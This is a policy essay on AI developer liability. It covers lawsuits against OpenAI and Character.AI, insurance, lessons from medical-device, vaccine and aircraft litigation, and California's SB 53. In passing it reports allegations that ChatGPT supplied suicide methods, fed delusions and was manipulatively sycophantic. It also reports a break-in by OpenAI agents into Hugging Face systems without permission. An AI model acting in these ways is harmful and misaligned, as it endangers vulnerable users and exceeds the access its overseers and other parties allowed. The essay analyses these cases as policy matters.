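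OpenAI faces many more suits. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and its claim that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

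Other people and several states have since sued OpenAI:

- In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, sued over GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI released the model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to agree with users.
- In December 2025, two estates sued over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, who killed her and then himself. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. One case is in state court and the other in federal court, and a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that both could continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
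- In April 2026, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits for negligence and a defective product. According to Michigan Public (2026), they say that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after the shooter's account had been flagged for planning gun violence.
- Survivors and victims' families have sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss their amended claims, as Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported.
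- On 13 and 14 October 2026, eight states, four individuals and a group seeking to bring a class action filed 13 complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

In February 2026, a California court put twelve of the injury cases under one judge, who can decide the preliminary questions they share. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still waiting for answers on 1 December. No injury suit against a chatbot maker appears to have reached a verdict yet.

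Social media cases are the closest guide to the damages AI developers might face. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars, and the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta expects to overturn it on appeal. A single such award would hardly affect a company like Meta, but Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* counts more than 2,700 suits alleging that social media and gaming platforms harmed their users' mental health. If they all ended in payments averaging $5 million, a hypothetical figure, the total would be more than $13.5 billion.

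Chatbot makers could eventually face as many claims. OpenAI's data from 2025 suggest that 0.15% of its users have a conversation in any given week that shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.35 million people out of 900 million users. Very few of them would have a good claim against OpenAI, but if only one in 500 did, there would be 2,700 claims.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

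Strict product liability applies only to products, so Character.AI argued in the Garcia case that its chatbot was a service. In May 2025, the federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claims. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the ruling as a finding that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of the case, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

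The two readings differ less than they seem to. The court decided only whether the case could go ahead, before anyone had tested the evidence. According to Moody's, the court allowed the claims because they concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The case then settled before a jury or an appeal court could consider the question, and one trial court in Florida can't decide it for the rest of the country.

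OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. If courts accept that ChatGPT is not a product, strict product liability claims will fail, but negligence claims can continue because they don't require a product. The argument about factual information could protect developers from much more, including the stroke patient's claim in the hospital example.

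Liability also depends on the type of injury. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the gambling company DraftKings had designed its product to be addictive, because New York requires a physical injury for product liability. Under that rule, a family could sue over a death, but a user whose chatbot had encouraged delusions might have no product liability claim.

### What the companies changed

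Character.AI made the biggest change. In autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it announced that users under 18 could no longer have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, since most of them concerned teenagers and the company gave up part of its audience. But the company cited only "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology, and politicians and the press were raising these questions as well as parents in court. The suits also helped create the political pressure. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) credits them with prompting new chatbot laws in California.

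Cause and effect are clearer in a copyright dispute. In 2025, Disney demanded in a letter that Character.AI stop using its characters, and the company removed chatbots such as Elsa and Darth Vader. Disney's demand was specific and cheap to meet, while the parents were asking for a safer chatbot, which is harder to define and build.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress. It has since introduced alerts for parents and set up an expert council on safeguards. Safety systems take more than a day to build, so some of the work was probably under way before the suit. Hindustan Times says that OpenAI added safeguards in summer 2025 after many reports of users having delusions or killing themselves. The lawsuits were one of several sources of pressure on the company.

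The evidence is weaker that lawsuits led OpenAI to remove GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The removal came three months after the seven suits over the model, but developers routinely retire old models. Another suit over GPT-4o came too late to influence the decision. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes how Wan Bowen, who had epilepsy, died on about 12 February after allegedly following ChatGPT's schedule for stopping her medicine. Her parents sued on 27 October, more than eight months after OpenAI withdrew the model.

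Neither company has published how much engineering work its changes took or how many users it lost because of them. The changes all affected products already on sale, and there is no sign that the injury suits delayed the training of new models.

### Suits over break-ins by AI agents

A suit over the Hugging Face break-in is more likely to affect research. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on section 1714.46, the new California rule that prevents a defendant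 from blaming the AI's autonomy. Even with that rule, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

LASST wants a court order more than money. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the order would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and require changes to how the company develops AI. Damages for one break-in might be small, but an order restricting how OpenAI tests its agents could delay every new model that needs such tests. The order could also prevent another break-in, which damages paid afterwards can't do.

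OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and LASST may not be the right party to bring it, since its own loss is the staff time it spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach and is not part of the suit. Victims that do business with a developer may often prefer to settle privately, which is another reason developers pay for only part of the harm they cause.

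Of the eight states that sued in October, only Iowa included a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state doesn't have to show that it lost money, as a private claimant usually does, so Iowa may find it easier than LASST to get a ruling on how developers should test agents.

OpenAI began to slow down before either suit was filed. ABC News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reduced the pace of development earlier in September and that the company then held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. The break-in and the scrutiny that followed explain those delays better than a lawsuit filed at the end of the month.

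### Defence costs and management time

No AI developer has published what it spends on defending injury suits or how much executive time they take. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI gives some idea of the burden, although it concerned the company's nonprofit mission rather than an injury. The trial in spring 2026 lasted three weeks and involved hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and private text messages. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI won, but only after witnesses had publicly called its chief executive, Sam Altman, dishonest. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even a successful defence can be expensive.

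Putting similar cases under one judge reduces the cost, because OpenAI can produce many of the same documents and argue the shared legal questions only once. The state suits raise the cost, because the eight states filed separately in October, even though they use the same lawyers and their complaints share long passages. With Florida's suit, courts in nine states will be considering many of the same claims. Copying a complaint costs a state very little, but OpenAI has to answer it in every court, and one state judge's ruling doesn't bind judges in the other states.

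These costs give developers a reason to settle even weak claims. Suppose a developer would have to spend $4 million to defend a suit that it has a 90% chance of winning, and would owe $10 million if it lost. Its expected cost is $5 million, so any settlement below that saves it money. Only $1 million of this comes from the chance of losing. The other $4 million is the cost of defending the suit, which a safer product reduces only if it prevents people from suing at all.

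### How insurance puts a yearly price on a lawsuit

Insurance replaces a large, uncertain loss with a smaller payment every year. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of facing a $10 million claim. Most will pay nothing, but a claim could bankrupt a small company. An insurer that covers all 1,000 can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If it charges each company $150,000, it collects enough to pay 15 claims. If the claims are independent, it will face more than 15 in only about one year in 20.

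This works only if the insurer knows that the chance of a claim is about 1%. If the chance is 3%, the insurer will pay out an average of $300 million a year, twice what it collects. Insurers usually estimate the chance from past claims, and AI has produced few of those. The scholars Schwarcz and Wolff, who defended California's choice of reporting over liability, point to cyber insurance, where companies kept many attacks secret. An unexpected wave of ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays) in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple the price for many customers. The data on AI could be worse because, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that an AI model wrote the code.

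Past claims also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. An insurer using last year's claims to set prices would be relying on data about agents that could do much less than this year's.

Claims may not be independent either. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose all 1,000 companies in the example use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a defect in it causes all their claims at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe $10 billion when the defect appeared. Covering that would take 67 years of premiums.

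Insurers were slow to react to these problems and are now withdrawing cover. Most cover for AI agents is what the industry calls "silent", meaning that it comes from policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes that don't mention AI. These policies may pay for harm caused by AI even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to add clauses excluding AI-related losses. They argue for much more AI insurance, but even they recommend that, at least for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models.

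The gap in insurance cover can slow adoption. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for advanced AI. The 60% figure doesn't show that they feared liability, since an AI agent's mistake can cost a business money even if nobody sues.

Leading developers do not publish how much liability cover they have. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry works together, which suggests that businesses can't buy that much today. Their report also considers a catastrophe that causes $100 billion of direct damage. Even a $10 billion policy, which Weil described as roughly the largest available, would pay for only a tenth of that. The damage could then spread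 if insurers suddenly stopped covering AI, much as construction projects stalled when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging careful customers less or refusing to cover careless ones. Some supporters of liability hope insurers would in effect regulate AI developers this way.

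Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI developers safer, because cyber insurers mostly failed to improve their customers' security. Their long questionnaires missed important details, such as how well a company had set up its encryption. Inspecting each customer properly would have told them more, but it might have driven customers to less demanding rivals. Insurers therefore based most prices on revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also had little evidence about which precautions worked. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information helped someone sue.

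According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers helped their customers limit what they paid after an attack but did little to prevent attacks. They expect AI insurers to do the same, hiring lawyers and requiring symbolic safeguards without making the models safer.

Trout (2025) accepts that insurers sometimes fail in this way and examines when they succeed. He expects them to add little for small risks, or for products that harm their own users, because those customers can already punish a careless company by leaving. He sees more potential for insurers to help with catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, because those victims have no business to withdraw and the developer might be overconfident or unable to pay.

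Insurers are unlikely to realise that potential by default, so Trout wants a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally they would all use one specialised mutual insurer that they owned together. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurance company that it owned alone, since the developer would still bear the risk.

He finds that such a scheme works best with no-fault liability, exclusive liability or both. No-fault liability is a form of strict liability, so the insurer would have to estimate the chance of an accident but not the chance that a jury would find the developer careless. Under exclusive liability, the law makes one company responsible for the whole harm even if others contributed, so the insurer wouldn't have to guess how a court would divide the blame. The law would also have to cap either the developer's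 liability or the amount of insurance it must buy, because no insurer can promise to pay an unlimited amount.

Under exclusive liability, a business that deployed an agent recklessly would owe nothing if the developer were the responsible company. A limit on liability leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any harm above it, and it weakens the developer's reason to prevent the worst accidents. These drawbacks are good reasons to confine the scheme to a narrow set of catastrophes and leave cases like the Raines' to ordinary law.

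Trout's proposal avoids some of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. A single insurer that developers had to use could inspect them thoroughly without losing them to a rival. But it would still have almost no past catastrophes to learn from. Trout and colleagues suggest using tests of the AI systems in place of past claims, just as cyber insurers can learn from experts who try to break into a customer's network. A test can show that a model is able to attack a hospital, but the insurer also needs to know how often such attacks will happen and how much damage they will do. An insurer owned by a few developers might also be lenient with its owners, or set terms that kept new competitors out.

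Insurers have reduced harm before. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the dangers of electricity, and Trout and colleagues also cite a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and helped to reduce deaths sharply. In both cases insurers could learn from frequent, visible harm. They might similarly reduce harm from AI agents that make frequent, small mistakes. For catastrophes, Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism fits the insurance that developers can buy today, while Trout's more hopeful view depends on a law that no legislature has passed.

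### Why small developers suffer more

The cost of a lawsuit depends more on the case than on the developer's size. If each suit costs $3 million to defend, ten suits cost $30 million whether the developer has 50 employees or 5,000. A large developer can spread that cost over many more customers. It can also employ its own lawyers, survive without insurance and wait years for an appeal.

No one has published a total for what AI developers spend on liability, so it can't be calculated as a share of their revenue. Their valuations give a rough idea of what they could afford. AP reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. The hypothetical $13.5 billion total for 2,700 suits would be about 1.6% of that. OpenAI would have to pay in cash, and so many defeats would probably lower its valuation, but it could plausibly survive. Character.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023,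 and the same bill would have been more than 13 times that amount.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Kentucky and Pennsylvania had both sued it that year (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The lawsuits weren't the only cause, and *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) emphasises how much cash the company was losing on its ordinary business. It could have failed without any lawsuits, but the prospect of more claims would have made it harder to attract a buyer or new investment.

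Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. If nobody buys the rest of the business, Character.AI plans to shut down its service, which more than 20 million people use every month. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company will have to share its remaining assets with other creditors. Google, a defendant in the same cases, settled them at the same time and is still releasing new models.

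## What other industries show about liability and new products

The suits against AI developers are too recent to show much about how liability affects the speed of development, so the best evidence comes from older industries. American businesses have complained for decades that product liability holds back innovation. In economic theory, it could either slow innovation or speed it up. A company that faces lawsuits over a product might replace it sooner, because the old version attracts more claims and customers will pay more for a safer one. Or it might release fewer products, because lawsuits take up money and employees' time.

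### New products during a lawsuit

The most detailed study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Galasso and Luo divided the market into 2,089 narrow categories, such as pulmonary valves, and recorded when each company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device. They then looked at what happened during mass litigation, in which one federal judge handles many similar suits together. In their summary, they count 37 of these proceedings, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies.

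In a year without litigation, a company had a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new device in a category where it was sued at some point. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Over a typical seven-year litigation, this meant about one fewer year with a new application in that category. Applications returned to their earlier level by around the second year after the litigation ended.

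Competitors selling the same type of device also applied less often, but their decline was about half as large. The sued companies introduced just as many products in other categories, including closely related ones. Their patenting didn't fall either, and may have risen. Research therefore seems to have continued while releases of that type of device slowed.

Something other than the lawsuits could have caused the decline. A dangerous device, for example, might lead to both lawsuits and fewer new products. Galasso and Luo found a similar decline after accounting for reported injuries and product recalls. But when they compared only very similar devices made by the same company, the estimate was half as large and only weakly significant. Two other methods, which used rule changes that made lawsuits more or less likely, produced estimates above 40%. The direction of the effect is therefore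 more certain than its size.

The study is also better evidence about small improvements than about major inventions, because about 99% of the new applications in the FDA's records for the period were for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The sample contains only leading companies, which can survive a long court case more easily than startups can.

### Why companies wait

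A company may delay a safer design because victims' lawyers could use it as evidence that the old design was defective. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, and that people in the industry told them companies worry about this.

The timing fits that explanation. Applications fell soon after the litigation began and recovered only after it ended, however long it lasted. If companies had only needed time to develop a safer device, those in the longest cases should have started releasing new products before the litigation ended. Companies may also have been waiting to learn what courts and regulators would accept as safe. The decline was about as large in cases the companies won as in the others, so it doesn't seem to depend on having to pay damages.

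American courts often exclude evidence of a later improvement when a claimant offers it to prove that the original product was defective. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to leave dangerous products unchanged. But in California, where many of the ChatGPT suits are pending, the state supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not apply to strict liability claims. A family suing there could therefore try to use OpenAI's newer safeguards as evidence that the earlier version was defective.

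OpenAI introduced alerts for parents anyway. An AI developer has a strong reason not to wait for a lawsuit to end, because millions of people keep using its product in the meantime and each new injury could lead to another claim. A device company has the same problem with devices already on sale, but it can't update a hip implant remotely.

The type of claim also matters. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were largely exempt from claims under state law. Lawsuits over those devices became less common, and the remaining suits no longer coincided with fewer new products, possibly because they concerned manufacturing faults rather than designs. Most injury suits against AI developers are about design, the kind of claim that seems to delay new products.

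### Whether the later products were safer

Galasso and Luo found that devices introduced during litigation had fewer reports of death, injury or malfunction than devices introduced before it, and that a smaller share of the reports involved death or injury. The improvement was larger for devices introduced after the litigation ended. Companies also devoted a larger share of their patents to safety during the lawsuits.

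But they had no data on how many patients used each device. A device with half as many users would probably have about half as many injuries, even if it were no safer. Doctors might also have stopped using that type of device on their sickest patients, which would make the newer versions look safer than they were.

Bad publicity may explain some of the improvement too. *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article by Galasso and Luo, describes how a Los Angeles hospital gave more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. After the hospital announced the error in 2009, the New York Times published more than 20 articles about it and similar accidents. Courts cleared the scanner manufacturers of liability because the errors were mainly due to how hospitals had set up the machines. Even so, patent applications for radiation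 safety more than doubled compared with those for other scanner features. The manufacturers had learned that hospitals would now pay for lower doses. Publicity can therefore redirect research towards safety even when manufacturers don't have to pay damages.

### How the threat of lawsuits affects research

Developers may respond to the threat of a lawsuit before anyone sues. In the 1980s, large American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally spent more on research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, estimated that liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15% at the average level of liability costs, so a company that would otherwise have spent $100 million on research would have spent $115 million. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies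 were redesigning products to avoid claims.

When liability costs were very high, the effect became negative. A company may then find it cheaper to withdraw a product or never introduce it than to make it safe enough to sell at a profit.

Galasso and Luo treat this result as evidence against the view that liability generally discourages innovation. In a 2012 review, Viscusi instead emphasised the negative effect of high liability costs and concluded that product liability often prevents innovations that would reduce accidents. He also cited Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd's estimate that American states' limits on liability had prevented 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades. These views are compatible if most companies had moderate liability costs and a few had extreme ones.

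The same law could affect AI developers differently depending on their size. Under the threat of thousands of suits, a developer as large as OpenAI might do more safety research, while one the size of Character.AI might leave the market.

Viscusi and Moore's 15% is only suggestive, because they compared companies with one another. Viscusi notes that industries with rapid technological change and many patents tend to have higher liability costs. Research may therefore lead to lawsuits, because new products carry unfamiliar risks, rather than the threat of lawsuits leading to research.

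### Making the users of a product liable

State laws that protected doctors from large claims provide a better test, because researchers can compare the same state before and after a law passed. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) used patents from 1985 to 2005 to study limits on damages for pain and suffering. States with these limits had about 14% fewer medical device patents than they would otherwise have had. Most of the decline came after five years. Patents for measuring and testing instruments outside medicine didn't change, so a general decline in research in those states probably doesn't explain the drop.

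The result may seem surprising, because the laws protected the doctors who buy medical devices. Galasso and Luo explain it with a simple model. A doctor chooses the technology with the highest value of

b − r·L

Here b is the benefit to the patient, r is the chance of a bad outcome, and L is the loss the doctor expects if the outcome is bad, including legal claims, lost time and damage to reputation.

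Suppose a new operation is worth $10,000 to the patient and has a 20% chance of going wrong, while a safer alternative is worth $8,000 and has a 5% chance. If liability for an operation that goes wrong costs the doctor $20,000, she values the new operation at $6,000 and the alternative at $7,000, so she chooses the alternative. If a new law halves that liability to $10,000, the values become $8,000 and $7,500, and she switches to the new operation. Limiting liability therefore increases demand for riskier technologies with larger benefits, but reduces demand for technologies that help doctors avoid accidents. The decline in patents suggests that the reduction in demand was the larger effect.

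The pattern across medical fields supports this explanation. The decline was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue most often, and small in dentistry and optics. The limits had no significant effect on the most valuable patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, and Galasso told Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, that they made no difference to the chance of developing very valuable technologies. The 14% fall in patents therefore doesn't mean patients lost 14% of the benefits of new devices. A sizeable part of the decline came from doctors who were inventors themselves. Few businesses that use AI build their own models, so the effect might be weaker in AI.

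The closest comparison for AI is a rule that makes a hospital liable when it relies on a model's mistaken advice. The hospital might buy software that checks the advice, which would encourage companies to develop such software. The hospital might also avoid a more useful model with unfamiliar risks. Liability for users could therefore speed up adoption of some AI products and slow adoption of others.

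### When the supplier gets sued

Liability clearly reduced research in the case of medical implants. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek made the leading jaw implant in the United States, using a plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay damages. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2019, an early version of a paper published in 2022) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's plastic, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from it in total.

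DuPont couldn't have raised its price enough to cover a risk like that. It stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest required implant makers to cover any legal costs and to prove they had enough insurance and other assets to do so.

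Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, there were 36% fewer patents for the remaining implants than if patenting had kept pace with other devices. The gap widened as more suppliers left. Applications to sell new implants also fell, so both research and release slowed.

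The shortage of materials explains the decline in implant patents more convincingly than a loss of public confidence in implants does. American companies' implant patents fell even compared with those of foreign companies, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Research on the plastics themselves didn't fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

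In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability as long as they weren't involved in designing or making the implants. Implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later. They didn't rise above the normal level to make up for the earlier decline, which suggests some research was lost, not just postponed. Galasso and Luo estimate the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate doesn't subtract the harm that some of those devices would have caused.

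Many AI companies are in a similar position to the implant makers because they build their products on another company's model. Suppose a startup uses OpenAI's model to sell a chatbot that advises people on their medicines, and the startup goes bankrupt after a series of accidents. If the victims can sue OpenAI for the full damages, OpenAI might refuse to supply medical startups, or supply only those with large insurance policies. Few startups could buy such a policy while insurers are excluding AI. Senator Blackburn's draft bill would increase this risk by making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable.

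The comparison is limited because DuPont had almost nothing to lose by leaving the implant market, whereas selling access to models is a large part of an AI developer's business. An AI developer can also monitor how customers use its model and block dangerous uses, which DuPont couldn't do with its plastic. The Brookings article discusses a theoretical paper by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier on when suppliers should pay for harm that a bankrupt producer can't cover. How well such a rule works depends on whether suppliers can tell safe producers from dangerous ones and charge them different prices. AI developers are probably better at telling their customers apart than DuPont was, though a developer that sells to thousands of startups can't inspect each one closely.

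### Vaccines and small aircraft

Vaccines and small aircraft are the standard American examples of lawsuits driving companies out of a market. In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, alleging that it had caused brain damage in their children. Some makers stopped selling it, and for a time the country depended on a single main supplier. The price rose from well under a dollar a dose to more than $11 in 1986, and the main supplier said most of this was to cover liability. Later research has largely failed to support the claim that the vaccine causes permanent brain damage.

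Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now have to seek compensation from a fund before they can sue a manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and families don't have to prove that anyone was careless to receive money from it.

Lawsuits convincingly explain the price increase but only partly explain why companies left the vaccine business. Companies had been leaving since well before these suits, and more left after the 1986 law. Vaccines were cheap, most people needed only a few doses, and governments bought a large share of them at low prices.

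Some evidence suggests that protection from lawsuits helped research. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies designed to increase vaccination led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the 1986 protection for manufacturers. The other two increased demand by recommending a vaccine for all infants and by paying for older people's flu vaccinations. Because the figure combines all three policies, it doesn't show how much of the increase came from protecting manufacturers.

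The decline was even larger for small aircraft. Viscusi reports that American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Pilot error caused 85% of crashes, but victims or their families sued aircraft companies after 90% of crashes. According to an earlier article by Viscusi, liability insurance cost an average of $100,000 per plane, and Cessna stopped making private planes. In 1994, Congress ended most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to resume production of small planes if the law passed, and it did so within a few years.

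Total shipments recovered much less, reaching 2,137 in 2003, which reversed only about 7% of the fall since 1978. The 1994 law still allowed suits over newer planes, so liability could have caused more than 7% of the decline. But other causes were clearly important. Fuel prices and interest rates rose sharply around 1980, a recession followed, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes that would last for decades.

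Liability also slowed the adoption of new planes by making them more expensive. A higher price can be useful if it makes buyers take account of the harm a product causes. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability can raise prices too much, because legal expenses average more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. Some people might therefore not have bought a plane even though they valued it at more than its full cost, including the harm from accidents.

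Some of the abandoned products might have made flying safer. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, says Unison Industries developed an electronic ignition system for small planes and dropped it after testing a prototype. The company explained that people had already sued it over crashes of planes that didn't contain its products. This is one company's explanation of its own decision, and there is no way to tell how many other products were dropped for the same reason.

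In each of these industries, companies may have had to pay for harm they did not cause. DuPont won all its trials and still spent $40 million, vaccine makers faced claims that later research didn't support, and aircraft makers were sued over pilots' mistakes. If so, the share of harm paid for in the formula for a developer's decisions would be above 1, and companies would have a reason to abandon even products worth more than the harm they cause. AI developers currently seem more likely to pay for too little of the harm, because victims struggle to prove causation. That could change if courts became much more willing to hold developers liable for their users' actions.

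### How far these findings apply to AI

Across these industries, the clearest effect of liability was to slow the release of new products. Research usually continued or increased, except when suppliers withdrew or liability costs were extreme. Adoption shifted towards safer products in medicine and fell where the cost of lawsuits raised prices, as with small planes.

AI developers would find it harder to delay their releases for as long as device companies did. They often release new versions months or even weeks apart, so a developer that waited seven years for a lawsuit to end would have almost nothing left to sell. It is more likely to settle, or to change the product during the case. Even a three-month pause could lose an AI developer customers to a rival with a better model, though it would hardly matter for a hip implant that will be on sale for ten years.

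Lawsuits over one product might also affect a company's other products more in AI than in medical devices. Only 28 of the 2,089 device categories had any mass litigation, and a company with a problem in its hip implants could go on releasing pacemakers. An AI developer may use the same model for a companion chatbot, a programming tool and a search engine. If a lawsuit over the chatbot led the developer to hold back its next model, improvements to all three would be delayed. The developer could avoid this by restricting only the dangerous use, as Character.AI did when it restricted teenagers' use of its chatbots.

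Having only a few large developers can help safety. After the CT scanner accidents, the largest manufacturers were the fastest to introduce scanners with much lower doses, and the industry agreed on new safety standards. A large company can spread the cost of safety research over more sales. Trout similarly argues that competition can leave each company with fewer sales and so less reason to pay for such research in advance. But when there are only a few developers, one lawsuit can affect much of the market. If rivals slowed down half as much as the defendant, as they did in medical devices, a suit against one leading AI developer could delay new models from all the leading developers.

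The biggest difference is who gets hurt. Patients and pilots use the products that might injure them, so a manufacturer can often charge more for a safer one. Viscusi points out that companies would make products safe enough without any liability if customers fully understood the risks to themselves. That incentive doesn't protect people who never buy the product. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that liability proposals for frontier AI, such as SB 1047, focus on harm to third parties when customers misuse a model. In the hospital case, the attacker wouldn't pay extra for a model that refused to help him. The developer would therefore have less commercial reason to research safeguards than a device company has to design a safer implant, and its decision would depend more on the damages it expected to pay.

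## How reporting requirements are meant to reduce risk

Reporting requirements make a developer disclose information rather than pay for the harm its model causes. They reduce risk only if they change what someone does. In the hospital case, a report on the model's hacking ability could have helped the stroke patient in two ways. The developer might have tested the model more carefully because it had to publish the results, or someone who read the report might have acted before the attack.

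### One model's reports, in order

Under California's SB 53, a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion that begins training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and manages the risks of using the model inside the company.

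"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow legal meaning. It is the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escaping control.

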